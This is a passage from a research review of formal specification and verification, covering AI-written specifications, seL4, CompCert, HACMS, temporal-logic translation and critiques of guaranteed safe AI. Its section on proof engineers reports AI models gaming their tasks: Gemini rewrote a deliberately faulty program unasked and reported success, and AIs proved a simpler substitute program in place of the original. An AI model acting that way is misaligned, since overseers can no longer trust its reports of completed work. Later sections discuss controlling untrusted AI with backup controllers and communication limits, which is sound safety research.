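Dai and colleagues try to stop the model from repeating its mistakes. They cut specifications it has already written into pieces and build two small formal languages from the pieces. They cut in different places for each language, so the model can't write a specification in one by copying its structure from the other. The model then writes the specification in both languages, and the method accepts the result only if a solver (a program that decides logical questions automatically) proves the two versions equivalent.

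In the experiments, the accepted specifications that allowed all the known correct outputs rejected 98.6% of faulty programs on HumanEval+, an expanded version of HumanEval, and 96.2% on the harder LiveCodeBench. For the best alternative, the figures were 92.8% and 78.3%. This is good evidence that independent formalizations can catch errors even when one model writes both, provided that something forces it to approach the task differently. The method reduces the human work of validation, but it can only accept or reject a specification. If the two versions disagree because the description is ambiguous, somebody still has to choose between them.

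### Asking the user

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, which settles ambiguities by asking the user about examples. A language model writes several candidate programs and tests. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the candidates disagree, shows the user an input with a possible output, and asks whether that output is right.

Lahiri gives an example in which the user wants "the shared elements from two lists." TiCoder first shows the user a test in which [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3], and the user accepts it. In the next test, [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user rejects this one, so TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeated elements. The user has decided how to handle repeats without reading any code or logic.

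*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), whose results Lahiri summarizes, tested whether this helps. Fifteen professional developers judged whether AI-generated code was correct. They were right 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. They also reported a lower mental load with TiCoder, and most preferred working with it. The benefit is large for answering a few questions, but the study was small and used benchmark problems.

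This kind of validation could scale well in one respect, because the user's effort depends on how many points in the request are unclear, not on how long the code or specification is. If five points have two readings each, five well-chosen questions can identify the right one of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A user who read a 50-page specification might still overlook one of those five points.

However, TiCoder can generate questions only about points on which its candidates disagree. If every candidate relies on a list containing no negative numbers, TiCoder won't generate a question about them. Lahiri adds that generating enough different candidates becomes expensive for large programs. The user's answers also settle only individual examples, so a guarantee for all inputs still requires a general specification that agrees with them. The developers in this study confirmed tests, and there is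 much less evidence about how well users can correct full logical specifications. Lahiri lists better ways for people and AI to work on these specifications together as an open problem.

### From short functions to real systems

The benchmark tasks are much simpler than most software people would want to verify. In VERINA, the median program has 9 lines and the median specification has 4. Yang and colleagues deliberately leave out memory use and runtime errors. Agarwal and colleagues exclude problems that use decimal fractions, and they define the data types before the model starts. Many safety requirements concern the things these tests omit.

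The descriptions are also unusually clear. Ye and colleagues found some of the original descriptions too short and ambiguous to write specifications from, so they expanded them by hand to state the intended behaviour and input types. That was sensible for a benchmark, but it means people had made many of the choices before the AI began. In ordinary software development, developers also have to find out what the description should say.

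A sorting function also finishes and returns one result, whereas much real software runs continuously, shares data and responds to events in an unpredictable order. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would mean for a program handling such events. Most programming work changes existing code, and specifying a change also means stating which old behaviour must stay the same. The tasks Chen and colleagues took from real projects have some of these features, which probably helps explain why the best score fell from 47.0% to 20.2%.

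3DGen, a system that Lahiri describes, produced an encouraging result outside the benchmarks. It used AI agents to translate the published standards for 20 real network data formats into a special-purpose language, and a verified tool then generated programs that read those formats safely. The system had the advantages of carefully written standards, a narrow language, and automatic tests for its drafts. Dalrymple's proposed firewall would share many of these advantages, so this result supports his choice of it as a first application.

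Agarwal and colleagues had an average of 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong ones for each problem, because thousands of competitors had already worked on the same contests. A hospital's drug-ordering system would have fewer such examples. The hospital could build a similar collection from past prescriptions and recorded errors, and its pharmacists could answer questions about unclear cases. But a rule about a new drug would have no such record, so pharmacists would have to decide which outputs are correct before anyone could test the specification.

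## Verified systems in practice: effort, bugs and practitioners' reports

Short functions are poor evidence of how much effort it takes to specify a whole system. Since the 2000s, engineers have verified a small number of complete systems, and some of them recorded where their time went and what failed afterwards. Most of these projects predate capable AI provers, so they help us estimate how much other work will remain once proofs take little effort. They provide evidence about all six parts of the work, particularly modelling, which the software benchmarks left out almost entirely.

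### Where the time went in seL4

Kleppmann's example of a laborious proof was the correctness proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel, which took 20 person-years. He didn't say how much work the specification took, but the team that built seL4 did.

The team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification describes what each operation does but not how. An executable specification, which the team generated automatically from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, adds the algorithms and data structures. The third level is the C code that runs on the machine. The team proved in Isabelle that the C code does only what the executable specification allows, and that the executable specification allows only what the abstract one allows.

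The abstract specification is loose in places. For example, the kernel may choose any ready task to run next, or none. A kernel that left the processor idle forever would satisfy that rule. The executable specification excludes this by fixing an order of priority.

| Work on seL4, to 2009 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 0.33 |
| Executable specification (setting up the translator) | 0.25 |
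| Haskell prototype, including design and testing | 2 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| Proof tools, libraries and research | 9 |
| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 |

The total is about 22.8 person-years. The two specifications took seven person-months, or 2.6% of it.

Suppose that proof takes a share p of a project's cost and becomes k times cheaper, while everything else costs the same as before. The new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

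(1 − p) + p/k.

For seL4, p is 20/22.8, or about 0.88. If proofs take a tenth of the effort, the whole project takes 0.12 + 0.088, or about 21% of its original effort. The table compares this with an imaginary project that spends half its effort on specification and half on proof. The middle column leaves out the nine person-years that the seL4 team spent on tools and research, since other projects can reuse the results.

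| Proof becomes cheaper by a factor of | seL4 (p = 0.88) | seL4 without tools and research (p = 0.80) | Specification is half the cost (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 60% | 75% |
| 10 | 21% | 28% | 55% |
| 100 | 13% | 21% | 50.5% |
| No limit | 12% | 20% | 50% |

The seL4 column is the best historical argument for expecting cheap verification, and it can be made stronger because AI now writes code as well as proofs. If both cost nothing, only the seven person-months of specification would remain, one thirty-ninth of the original effort. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, specifying an operating-system kernel would cost about $117,000. The seL4 team cites an industry rule of thumb by which a conventional high-level security certification would have cost $87 million and provided less assurance. On these figures, anyone who builds critical software could afford a specification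 even without AI's help in writing it.

### What the seven months leave out

The abstract specification kept changing after its first four months. While proving that the executable specification matched it, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of these changes fixed bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. The team counted the time spent on these changes as part of the proof, which took eight person-years. If even a tenth of that time went into reconsidering what the kernel should do, the specifications took more than twice as long as the table suggests. Counting the Haskell prototype as specification, because the executable specification came from it, would also raise specification's share of the effort from 2.6% to 11%.

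Still, most of the 20 person-years look like work that an AI prover could take over. About 80% of the effort in that same stage went into invariants, which are facts that remain true whatever the kernel does. One of the simplest is that only the idle task is ever in the idle state. The team needed more than 150 invariants, many of them complex. Like the auxiliary definitions that provers introduce, invariants don't have to be checked against what the user wanted, because the proof fails if they are wrong or useless.

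Modelling took little time partly because the team assumed that the C compiler, the hardware and the short pieces of assembly code worked correctly, and left out about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. They relied on ordinary testing for the instructions that clear the processor's caches. These assumptions are reasonable for a kernel, because other engineers design chips and compilers to published standards, but the owner of the heating controller has to model how the room behaves.

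The requirements also grew after 2009. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe further proofs that the machine code matches the C code, that the kernel enforces access rights, and that it controls the flow of information. The original specification described each operation but didn't itself state that one program can't read another's secrets. Somebody had to formulate that requirement separately, and the seven months don't include that work.

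Maintaining the proof also takes work, and the amount depended less on how much code changed than on how many invariants the change affected. One new system call took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove correct. When the team introduced single-use permissions for replying to messages, they changed less than 5% of the code but spent about a person-year repairing the proof. An AI prover might now do most of that repair, though people would still have to review any changes to the specification.

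The team had some advantages that the first verified hospital system would lack. seL4 belongs to the established L4 family of kernels, so its designers already had a good idea of what it should do. They could also adapt the code to suit the proof, for example by avoiding calls through function pointers. In *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) count such changes among a proof's drawbacks and ask how much users gain on balance.

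A forecast based on seL4 depends on whether the next system has a similar split of effort between specification and proof. If a project splits its effort equally between the two, a tenfold reduction in proof effort makes specification 91% of what remains.

### Bugs where the proof stops

Effort figures don't show whether the specifications were good enough. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers that must stay consistent even when messages arrive late or a machine crashes. The researchers read the code, tested it under simulated network and disk faults, and checked whether a bug in one system also existed in the others.

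The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. None were in the protocols that keep the computers consistent, although the researchers searched for more than eight months and looked for protocol bugs in particular. Protocol bugs are common even in mature unverified systems, so the proofs evidently worked.

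Most of the shim-layer bugs came from wrong assumptions about the verified code's surroundings. Verdi's server crashed when it received only part of a client's request, because its code relied on each request arriving in one piece. Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one, so a user might see the answer to a message but not the message itself. In another case, verified code ran out of memory when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because the model left out memory limits. These are modelling errors, like the open window in the heating example.

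One of the two specification bugs shows that people can disagree even about a well-known requirement. Suppose a client asks IronFleet to add 1 to a counter, and the network delivers the request twice. IronFleet's code recognized the duplicate and ignored it, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues turned off duplicate detection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a counter to reach any value after a single operation. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that, as they understood it, the consistency property they had promised didn't include handling each request exactly once. They added a code comment saying so.

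The other specification bug was in a check that Chapar applied to an example photo-sharing program. The check should have confirmed that if the post announcing a photo was present, the photo was too. Instead it tested for the post again, just after the program had found it, so the check could never fail.

Bugs in the verification tools could also mislead developers. IronFleet's build program failed to detect the message that its prover had crashed, so it reported any program as verified. None of the tool bugs were in the parts that reason about proofs, which fits the idea that a small trusted core can be made very reliable.

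Fonseca and colleagues studied only three research prototypes, and they warn against generalizing from the 16 bugs. Still, some of their results are encouraging for validation with little effort. The faulty interfaces were typically only a few hundred lines long, and the researchers built a set of testing tools that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. One tool disables random parts of a program and checks whether it still passes verification, much as later benchmarks test specifications on altered programs. For three IronFleet functions, it took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to rediscover the missing requirement. A language model that can guess which changes matter would probably need far fewer attempts.

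### CompCert and the value of reuse

The CompCert compiler has a similar history. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular processor, and CompCert comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the bugs found in CompCert, none of which were in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the processor's instructions. Two concerned rare cases in the rules for reading C programs, and a few were errors in the formal descriptions of processors.

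*Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) gives examples from CompCert, which printed one rarely used instruction incorrectly. For two others, the formal description left out the fact that they overwrite certain registers (small stores inside the processor). A compiler that kept a needed value in one of those registers would lose it, and a correct proof based on that description would not reveal the problem.

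CompCert nevertheless has many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers, according to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) reports that engineers trust it enough to use it in a control platform for nuclear safety systems, though they strictly avoid the extensions that its proof doesn't cover.

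CompCert must preserve the meaning of every program it translates, so the people who formally described C and the processors did that work once for all its users. This supports Dalrymple and colleagues' argument that a good specification can take a lot of effort to write but little when that effort is spread over many uses. The argument applies best to components that many systems share. Engineers at a nuclear plant can reuse CompCert's specification, but they still have to decide when the reactor should shut down.

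### Narrow specifications and a helicopter

A specification can be useful even if it covers only a small part of what people want. The best evidence comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a DARPA programme to protect vehicles from hackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the programme began by giving a "Red Team" of professional attackers six weeks with each vehicle and its source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. In one demonstration, they took control of a small quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer.

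Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, using new programming languages that exclude many common errors. The result had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved three properties of the whole system:

- It is memory safe, which rules out a large class of attacks that make a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory.
- It discards every message that is malformed or doesn't come from an authenticated sender.
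- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually affects the motor controller.

After 16 months, the Red Team tried again. They had another six weeks and full access to the source code and design documents, but they couldn't break in.

The researchers later applied the approach to Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter. Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding, and the design used seL4 to keep the helicopter's subsystems apart. According to DARPA (2025), the Red Team attacked the helicopter in flight at the end of the programme, with two test pilots on board, and failed. The pilots noticed no difference in how it flew.

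None of the three properties requires the quadcopter to fly well, avoid a building or follow sensible orders, so an operator with valid credentials could still crash it. The properties were comparatively easy to specify because they concern software and messages, and because memory safety means much the same thing in every program. Dalrymple's proposed firewall would have the same advantage.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, so authentication and better programming languages would have helped a great deal without any proofs. The Red Team also had to attack remotely, because the programme excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct. Six weeks without a successful attack is strong evidence of security, but it doesn't prove that no attack exists. Even so, few safety programmes have undergone a test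 this demanding, and the specification behind it fits in three sentences.

### What practitioners find difficult

In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 practitioners from 17 institutions about what makes verifying software difficult, and analysed 29 of the interviews. Nine of the 30 worked in industry and 21 in universities or the public sector, though 27 of the interviews covered projects in industrial settings. Fourteen participants were students, most of them doctoral, and 17 had helped to develop tools they used.

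| What interviewees raised | Number (of 29) |
|---|---|
| Verification takes a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Automated verifiers are slow | 16 |
| Doing the proof is among the hardest parts | 12 |
| Proofs are hard to maintain as the code changes | 12 |
| Verification needs well-defined requirements | 11 |
| Requirements are hard to express formally | 7 |
| It is hard to decide how strong a specification should be | 5 |
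| The sheer amount of specification is overwhelming | 4 |

Brugger and colleagues were surprised to find that specification, rather than proof, was the bottleneck in some cases. One participant said that the difficulty lay in writing down what someone intends in any form, whether natural language or logic. Another described the problem of finding a property strong enough to be worth proving but weak enough to be provable. Better provers should make that trade-off easier, since engineers would no longer have to weaken a specification just to finish the proof.

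The counts are a poor guide to how much effort each problem takes, because interviewees talked about whatever came to mind instead of ranking a fixed list. Proof also came up more often than any single difficulty with specifications, so the study doesn't support the claim that specification was already the main obstacle in most projects. The comment by 11 people that verification needs clear requirements may matter more for forecasts, because it suggests that engineers tend to choose projects that are easy to specify. If so, writing specifications would take more effort elsewhere than it did in completed projects such as seL4.

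Validation of specifications was still mostly manual. Participants reviewed them by hand or checked them against documentation and test cases, and one said that specifications are harder to understand than code. Eight participants looked forward to AI that would help write specifications and proofs.

The timing of costs also affects whether clients accept them. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* lists writing specifications among the expenses that come before any benefit, along with proofs, training and learning about the client's field. A client would rather pay a little, see a few bugs found, and then decide whether to continue. Cheaper proofs reduce one of these expenses, but a client whose requirements are unclear still has to pay for months of discussion first.

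### Proof engineers who work with AI

In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025), Dodds describes using Anthropic's coding agent to formalize a 2009 paper he co-wrote, which presents a logic for concurrent programs. He acted as project manager and wrote almost no Lean himself. About halfway through the plan, the project had 2,535 lines, of which about 1,232 were proof.

Dodds was surprised that the agent could do this at all, but he thought the work had taken much longer than it would have by hand. Most of its mistakes were easy to correct. The ones that took the most work to fix were rare misunderstandings that Lean's checks could not catch. The agent wrote these misunderstandings into the comments and later took the comments as correct. Removing such an error required an expert who understood the whole theory.

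The agents that formalized textbooks in 2026 needed much less guidance, so Dodds's concern about slowness is probably out of date. His concern about definitions still applies. He trusted the theorems because Lean had checked them, but he was much less sure of the definitions and expected a careful audit of them to be arduous. By his line counts, about half the code was not proof, and he puts the share of definitions even higher.

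His account also helps explain seL4's 300 changes. He once wanted to prove that grouping doesn't matter when several things are combined, as in (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). The theorem was false because of how he had represented the objects, so he had to change the representation and the definitions and proofs that used it. The agent did this under close supervision, after one failed attempt. Much of the work that engineers record as proof consists of such revisions, and AI can evidently do some of them.

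In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, two other proof engineers, Dougherty and von Hippel (2026), warn that AI-written formal work can be just as careless as other AI-written work. An AI may find a program too complicated to verify, write a simpler version without the original's bugs, and prove that version correct. They saw something similar when they gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked for tests. Gemini corrected the program unasked, tested its own version and reported success.

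Comparing the original program with its formal model on many inputs would often catch such a mismatch, and von Hippel has done this for a real networking protocol. A reader of the post suggested writing the software in Lean, so that the program is also the model. That would remove one source of error, but another commenter expected most programmers to stay with Python and TypeScript.

Dougherty and von Hippel are still hopeful. They think the way forward is mainly better methods for eliciting and validating specifications, and that language models could help with this far more than they have so far. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, is more doubtful. He thinks knowing what we want is "the part we may not be able to outsource", so he would let the verifier check the answer but have a person check that the question is the right one.

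Better elicitation wouldn't settle how much of the world a model has to include. Software runs on a chip, and the chip may control a reactor. Dougherty and von Hippel point out that each further layer lengthens the formal statement, so people have more to review. Engineers often avoid this by leaving the lower layers unspecified, so that the theorem holds however those layers behave. The seL4 team did this with much of the hardware. But a theorem about a reactor's temperature can't hold for every way a reactor might heat up, so somebody has to describe how this particular reactor heats up.

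## Specifying physical systems and the behaviour of AI systems

If a description of how a reactor heats up is wrong, a proof based on it guarantees little about the real reactor. A safety specification often has to include probabilities, because pumps fail at random. It also needs a definition of harm, on which the plant's owners and neighbours may disagree. A theorem about prime numbers needs no physical model, probabilities of failure or definition of harm. Researchers have measured how well AI translates safety rules into logic, and we can also learn something about definitions and validation from their results. There is far less evidence about modelling, and almost none about choice.

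### What ARIA wants to be able to express

Engineers have to model a system before they can verify it, and Ammann's 2026 plan for ARIA begins with modelling. Engineers already have many modelling languages, such as differential equations for a heated room or Markov processes (chains of random steps) for a machine that breaks down unpredictably. A power grid needs several at once, because its switches are on or off, its voltages vary continuously, demand is partly random, and its controller may contain a neural network. ARIA is therefore funding research on a common language in which AI agents and human experts can combine such models.

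This language has to express two kinds of uncertainty. Under Bayesian uncertainty, the modeller assigns a probability to each possibility. Under Knightian uncertainty, the modeller can list the possibilities but has no basis for assigning probabilities. Suppose the room with the heating controller has a 1% chance of getting too cold tonight if the window is closed and a 40% chance if it is open. If the owner leaves the window open one night in twenty, the overall chance is

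0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%.

If nobody knows how often the window is open, the lowest bound that is sure to hold is 40%. That bound relies on fewer assumptions, but it wouldn't reassure the owner.

Ammann compares the project's highest ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL and most business databases. The comparison also suggests a limit, because any company can record its stock in SQL, but somebody still has to count it.

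Specifications in this plan are claims about probabilities over time, and they may compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Ammann's example is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to the AI doing nothing. One way to write it is

P(harm | the AI acts) ≤ P(harm | the AI does nothing) + δ,

where δ is the extra risk that people will accept. Nobody can observe both courses of events on the same day, so at least one of these probabilities has to come from the world model.

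Somebody also has to decide what "nothing" means. Suppose an AI already runs a grid that would have a 30% chance of a blackout if the AI stopped. The AI could then have a 29% chance of causing a blackout and still satisfy the specification with δ = 0. Comparing the AI with the grid's former human operators would probably be much stricter, though the formula would look the same.

ARIA's plan is more concrete about search, where it relies on certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as a system settles down, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. For systems too complicated for a handwritten certificate, Ammann hopes that AI can train a neural network to serve as one. If this works, it would bring much of the advantage of a proof kernel to physical systems. But as with the open window, a mistake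 about the friction could make the certificate worthless for the real pendulum.

### Temporal logic in one formula

Many safety requirements are about the order of events, and engineers often write them in temporal logic. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". A simple traffic rule might be

G(siren → F stopped).

In words, whenever a siren is approaching, the car is stopped at that moment or at some later one. A computer can check this formula against a trace, a record of what was true at each moment. If the siren approaches and the car drives on for two steps and then stops, the trace satisfies the formula, but if the car keeps moving until the trace ends, the trace violates it.

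"Eventually" sets no deadline, so a driver who stops an hour later also complies. An engineer could add a time limit, such as ten seconds, but somebody would have to choose the number and decide what a driver should do in a tunnel.

### Robot commands and traffic law

Early tools for translating natural language into temporal logic matched sentences against fixed patterns. Large language models are now the most common approach, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), and they beat earlier neural translators on shared benchmarks.

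English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, found that systems score almost perfectly on existing benchmarks, which use short, artificial sentences and test only whether a system gets the logical structure right. English and Walker built a benchmark that also tests grounding, which means connecting a phrase such as "the loading door" to the right variable in a described environment. It has thousands of specifications for three environments, and the systems they tested struggled with the grounding.

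*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that, on translations that required this kind of context, 93.7% of its system's formulas were grammatical, and 86.2% passed further checks that they could be satisfied and weren't trivial. Only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula, so at least 58% passed every automatic check and were still wrong. The best general model in the comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 15.4% when shown five examples. It is an old model, and current ones would probably do much better.

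The most informative study, *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026), covers both robot commands and real law. It had two general language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, write four drafts of each formula. A program then found traces that some drafts allowed and others forbade. A language model judged those traces against the original text, and the drafting models revised their formulas until the formulas largely matched. Search helps with validation here because the program can find every difference between two formulas without any information about their purpose.

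| | Robot commands | Virginia driving law |
|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 98 | 108 |
| Average length | 9 words | 273 words |
| First drafts all equivalent | 86.7% | 25.0% |
| Result | 87.8% equivalent to the reference | 89 of 106 passed a partial check |
| Who judged | A program, using existing reference formulas | The researchers, one trace per law |

The score for robot commands rose to 96.4% after Saha and colleagues removed ambiguous items and reworded a few others. One ambiguous command was to go first to A, then to B and stay there. The reference formula lets the robot visit B before A, but the researchers think the word "first" rules this out. They removed 60 ambiguous items, almost a third of the total in two datasets. A single model with five examples scored 93.4% on the cleaned-up robot commands, so comparing drafts helped only a little on them.

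The driving law had no reference formulas, so the researchers checked each result in a way that took less work. A program found a shortest trace that the formula forbids, and two of the researchers decided whether the law forbids it too, with a third to settle disagreements. Of the formulas checked, 89 (84%) passed. This is encouraging because the texts averaged 273 words and many had exceptions and cross-references. But the check can only catch formulas that forbid something legal, not those that permit something illegal, and in the software experiments, AI-written specifications for single functions often permitted too much.

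A formula that Saha and colleagues present as an example of their system's strengths has this fault. Virginia law requires drivers to pull over for an emergency vehicle and stay there until it has passed. The formula requires that the car eventually be stopped at the edge of the road, and stay there until no emergency vehicle is approaching or an officer takes over. Suppose a driver ignores an ambulance and parks at the edge of the road ten minutes after it has passed. No ambulance is approaching by then, so the duty to stay ends at once and the driver satisfies the formula. Their check would not have revealed the problem, because a trace in which the car never stops breaks both the formula and the law.

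Definitions caused the most trouble. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the driving laws and write a vocabulary of 352 basic statements, such as "the car is stopped", from which the other models built their formulas. One law describes aggressive driving in detail, including speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings. The translation was

G(¬aggressive driving).

This formula seems accurate as a translation, but a car's software could not check it, because all of the law's content depends on a definition of "aggressive driving" that nobody wrote. The vocabulary also had no statements for distances and speeds, so the models often left them out. A better vocabulary could fix this, and newer models may well write one, since the law lists what counts as aggressive.

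### A list of connections and a question of authorization

For some requirements, there is no such list. Consider two rules for an AI agent that can use a computer. One is "the agent opens no connection outside this list." If L is the list of permitted destinations, the rule is

G(for every destination d: the agent connects to d → d is in L).

The rule takes one line to write if engineers already have a model of the network. The model must specify, for example, whether a program the agent starts counts as the agent, and whether looking up an address counts as a connection. Engineers can answer these questions because they designed the network and published its protocols. A firewall can then enforce the rule. The rule may not be enough, since a permitted mail server can forward data anywhere, but everyone can see what it covers.

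The other rule is "the agent does nothing its user has not authorized." It also seems to fit on one line:

G(for every action a: the agent does a → a is authorized).

As with aggressive driving, a rule that an AI agent may take only authorized actions names the difficulty without resolving it. Suppose the user writes, "Book me a cheap flight to Rome." She may or may not have authorized a nonrefundable ticket, a €20 seat fee, or sending her passport number to an unfamiliar website. The definition of "authorized" fails because nobody has decided whether it includes such actions. Better translation wouldn't help, since the rule's logical structure is already right, and a better prover can't make those decisions. If someone defined every action as authorized, the prover would immediately prove that the agent follows the rule.

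Developers can avoid part of the problem by treating written instructions as the definition of what an agent may do. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that translates an agent's instructions, descriptions of its tools and any policy documents into rules in Cedar, a language for authorization policies. A program rejects rules that are ungrammatical, contradictory or vacuous, and a language model assesses whether the rest match the instructions. Separate software then enforces the rules while the agent works. This should work well for a rule such as "refund no more than $100". But somebody still has to decide what the agent may do in cases the instructions don't cover, just as the user's instructions didn't cover the seat fee.

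Amazon uses a similar approach to compare an AI's answers with a written policy. *VERAFI* (2025) describes Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks as a practical version of the method of Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model turns the policy into logical rules for an automatic solver, and each rule also has a version in ordinary language. Suppose a company's policy is that employees qualify for parental leave after a year. A model might write

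qualifies → at least 12 months of service,

or it might reverse the arrow. If a chatbot tells someone with six months of service that she qualifies, the solver will find a contradiction with the first rule but not with the reversed one. The sentence was probably meant to imply both. Much therefore depends on whether someone who knows the policy reviews the rules.

*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) tested language models on access-control policies, which determine who may use which files or services. The models explained policies in words and then tried to rebuild them from their own explanations. The best reasoning model produced an equivalent policy 93.7% of the time, while models without extended reasoning did so 15.4% to 45.8% of the time. The reasoning models were worse at predicting how a policy would treat particular requests, scoring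 59.1% to 67.9%. Running a policy on examples is therefore a more reliable way to learn what it allows than asking the model. The original policies were already formal, so the models didn't have to find out what anyone wanted.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Critics of guaranteed safe AI often focus more on modelling than on translation. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) raised five objections to the proposals by Tegmark and Omohundro and by Dalrymple and colleagues. Omohundro replied to Dickson online, and Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* later addressed several critics.

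Dickson, like Fetzer before him, points out that proofs are about symbols and not about the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would then reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

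Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but she argues that the model needs to be sound, not exact. A sound model can leave much unspecified, as long as everything it implies is true. For instance, it might put a limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. Our proof about the heating controller used this kind of model, requiring only that the outside temperature be between −6 and 21 °C.

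This is a good answer in principle, but Ammann's main practical example doesn't establish it. She describes a table-tennis robot whose designers modelled the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but she acknowledges that nobody certified how far the springs might differ from real rubber. One commenter on her reply, who had declined to co-author Dalrymple's paper, doubts that anyone can produce sound models that aren't vacuous. The heating example partly supports this doubt, because not knowing about one window raised the bound from 2.95% to 40%. The translation studies don't address how often this happens in real systems, which is an empirical question.

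Dickson also says his opponents promise zero failures, which is unfair to the 2024 proposal. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm, and ARIA's example does this.

Guarantees that cover only short periods can still be useful. In one design that Ammann describes, a capable but untrusted AI controls a system while a simple backup controller stands by. The verifier only has to show that, for the next two steps, the backup could still bring the system to safety. If it can't, the backup takes over. The model then has much less to predict, but it must still accurately represent what the backup can do. With Dalrymple's error rate of 0.001 per step, the confidence for ten steps is 99%. After a hundred consecutive ten-step periods, it is back down to 37%, unless operators use what they observe to correct the model.

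Dickson also objects that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He argues that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one minimal cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation seems even harder to model, because a real photograph can mislead people when presented out of context.

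Both replies on DNA replace the question with one that needs less modelling. Omohundro would have a biosafety board list the permitted sequences and would require the synthesis machine to refuse all others. This rule has the same form as the list of connections, and it is short because the difficult judgement is left to the board. But a useful list could be enormous, and researchers would constantly want to add to it.

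Ammann proposes checking whether any protein encoded by a virus could help it enter a human cell. This requires comparing pairs of proteins instead of simulating a body. Because the model is cautious, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann admits that the check is too hard for current methods. It also leaves out another danger Dickson mentions, that someone could insert harmful DNA directly into a cell.

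Ammann largely concedes the point about misinformation. She doesn't think her approach can make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open. Another commenter asked how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology. A third suggested limiting what the AI can communicate instead. If the AI must prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. People could then limit how many answers they accept. This commenter acknowledged that nobody knows how many would be safe, and that the timing of an answer might leak more information.

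No published test appears to measure whether AI can write formal models of biology or human behaviour that are accurate enough to support a safety proof. The tests on robot commands and traffic rules don't measure this because they required AI to describe what should happen rather than predict what would happen.

A third objection is that even a perfect model of the body would need detailed data about a particular body to start from. Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024 and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 1.4 billion terabytes. Ammann replies that only exact predictions require complete data, and for many purposes she is right. Keeping a room warm, for example, doesn't require knowing the position of every air molecule. But a guarantee still requires trustworthy limits on whatever remains unmeasured,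 and wider limits make the guarantee weaker.

Dickson's fourth objection is the most relevant to how much work specifications will take. In 2024 he accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he saw little evidence that it would help with modelling and specification. Experts had already put millions of hours into such models, so he doubted that adding many expert-level AIs would make a decisive difference. He concluded that major help would come only with superintelligence, which would be too late. Ammann expected AI modelling assistants, like the copilots in ARIA's first plan, to arrive soon. Omohundro relied mainly on progress in mathematics, and cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026.

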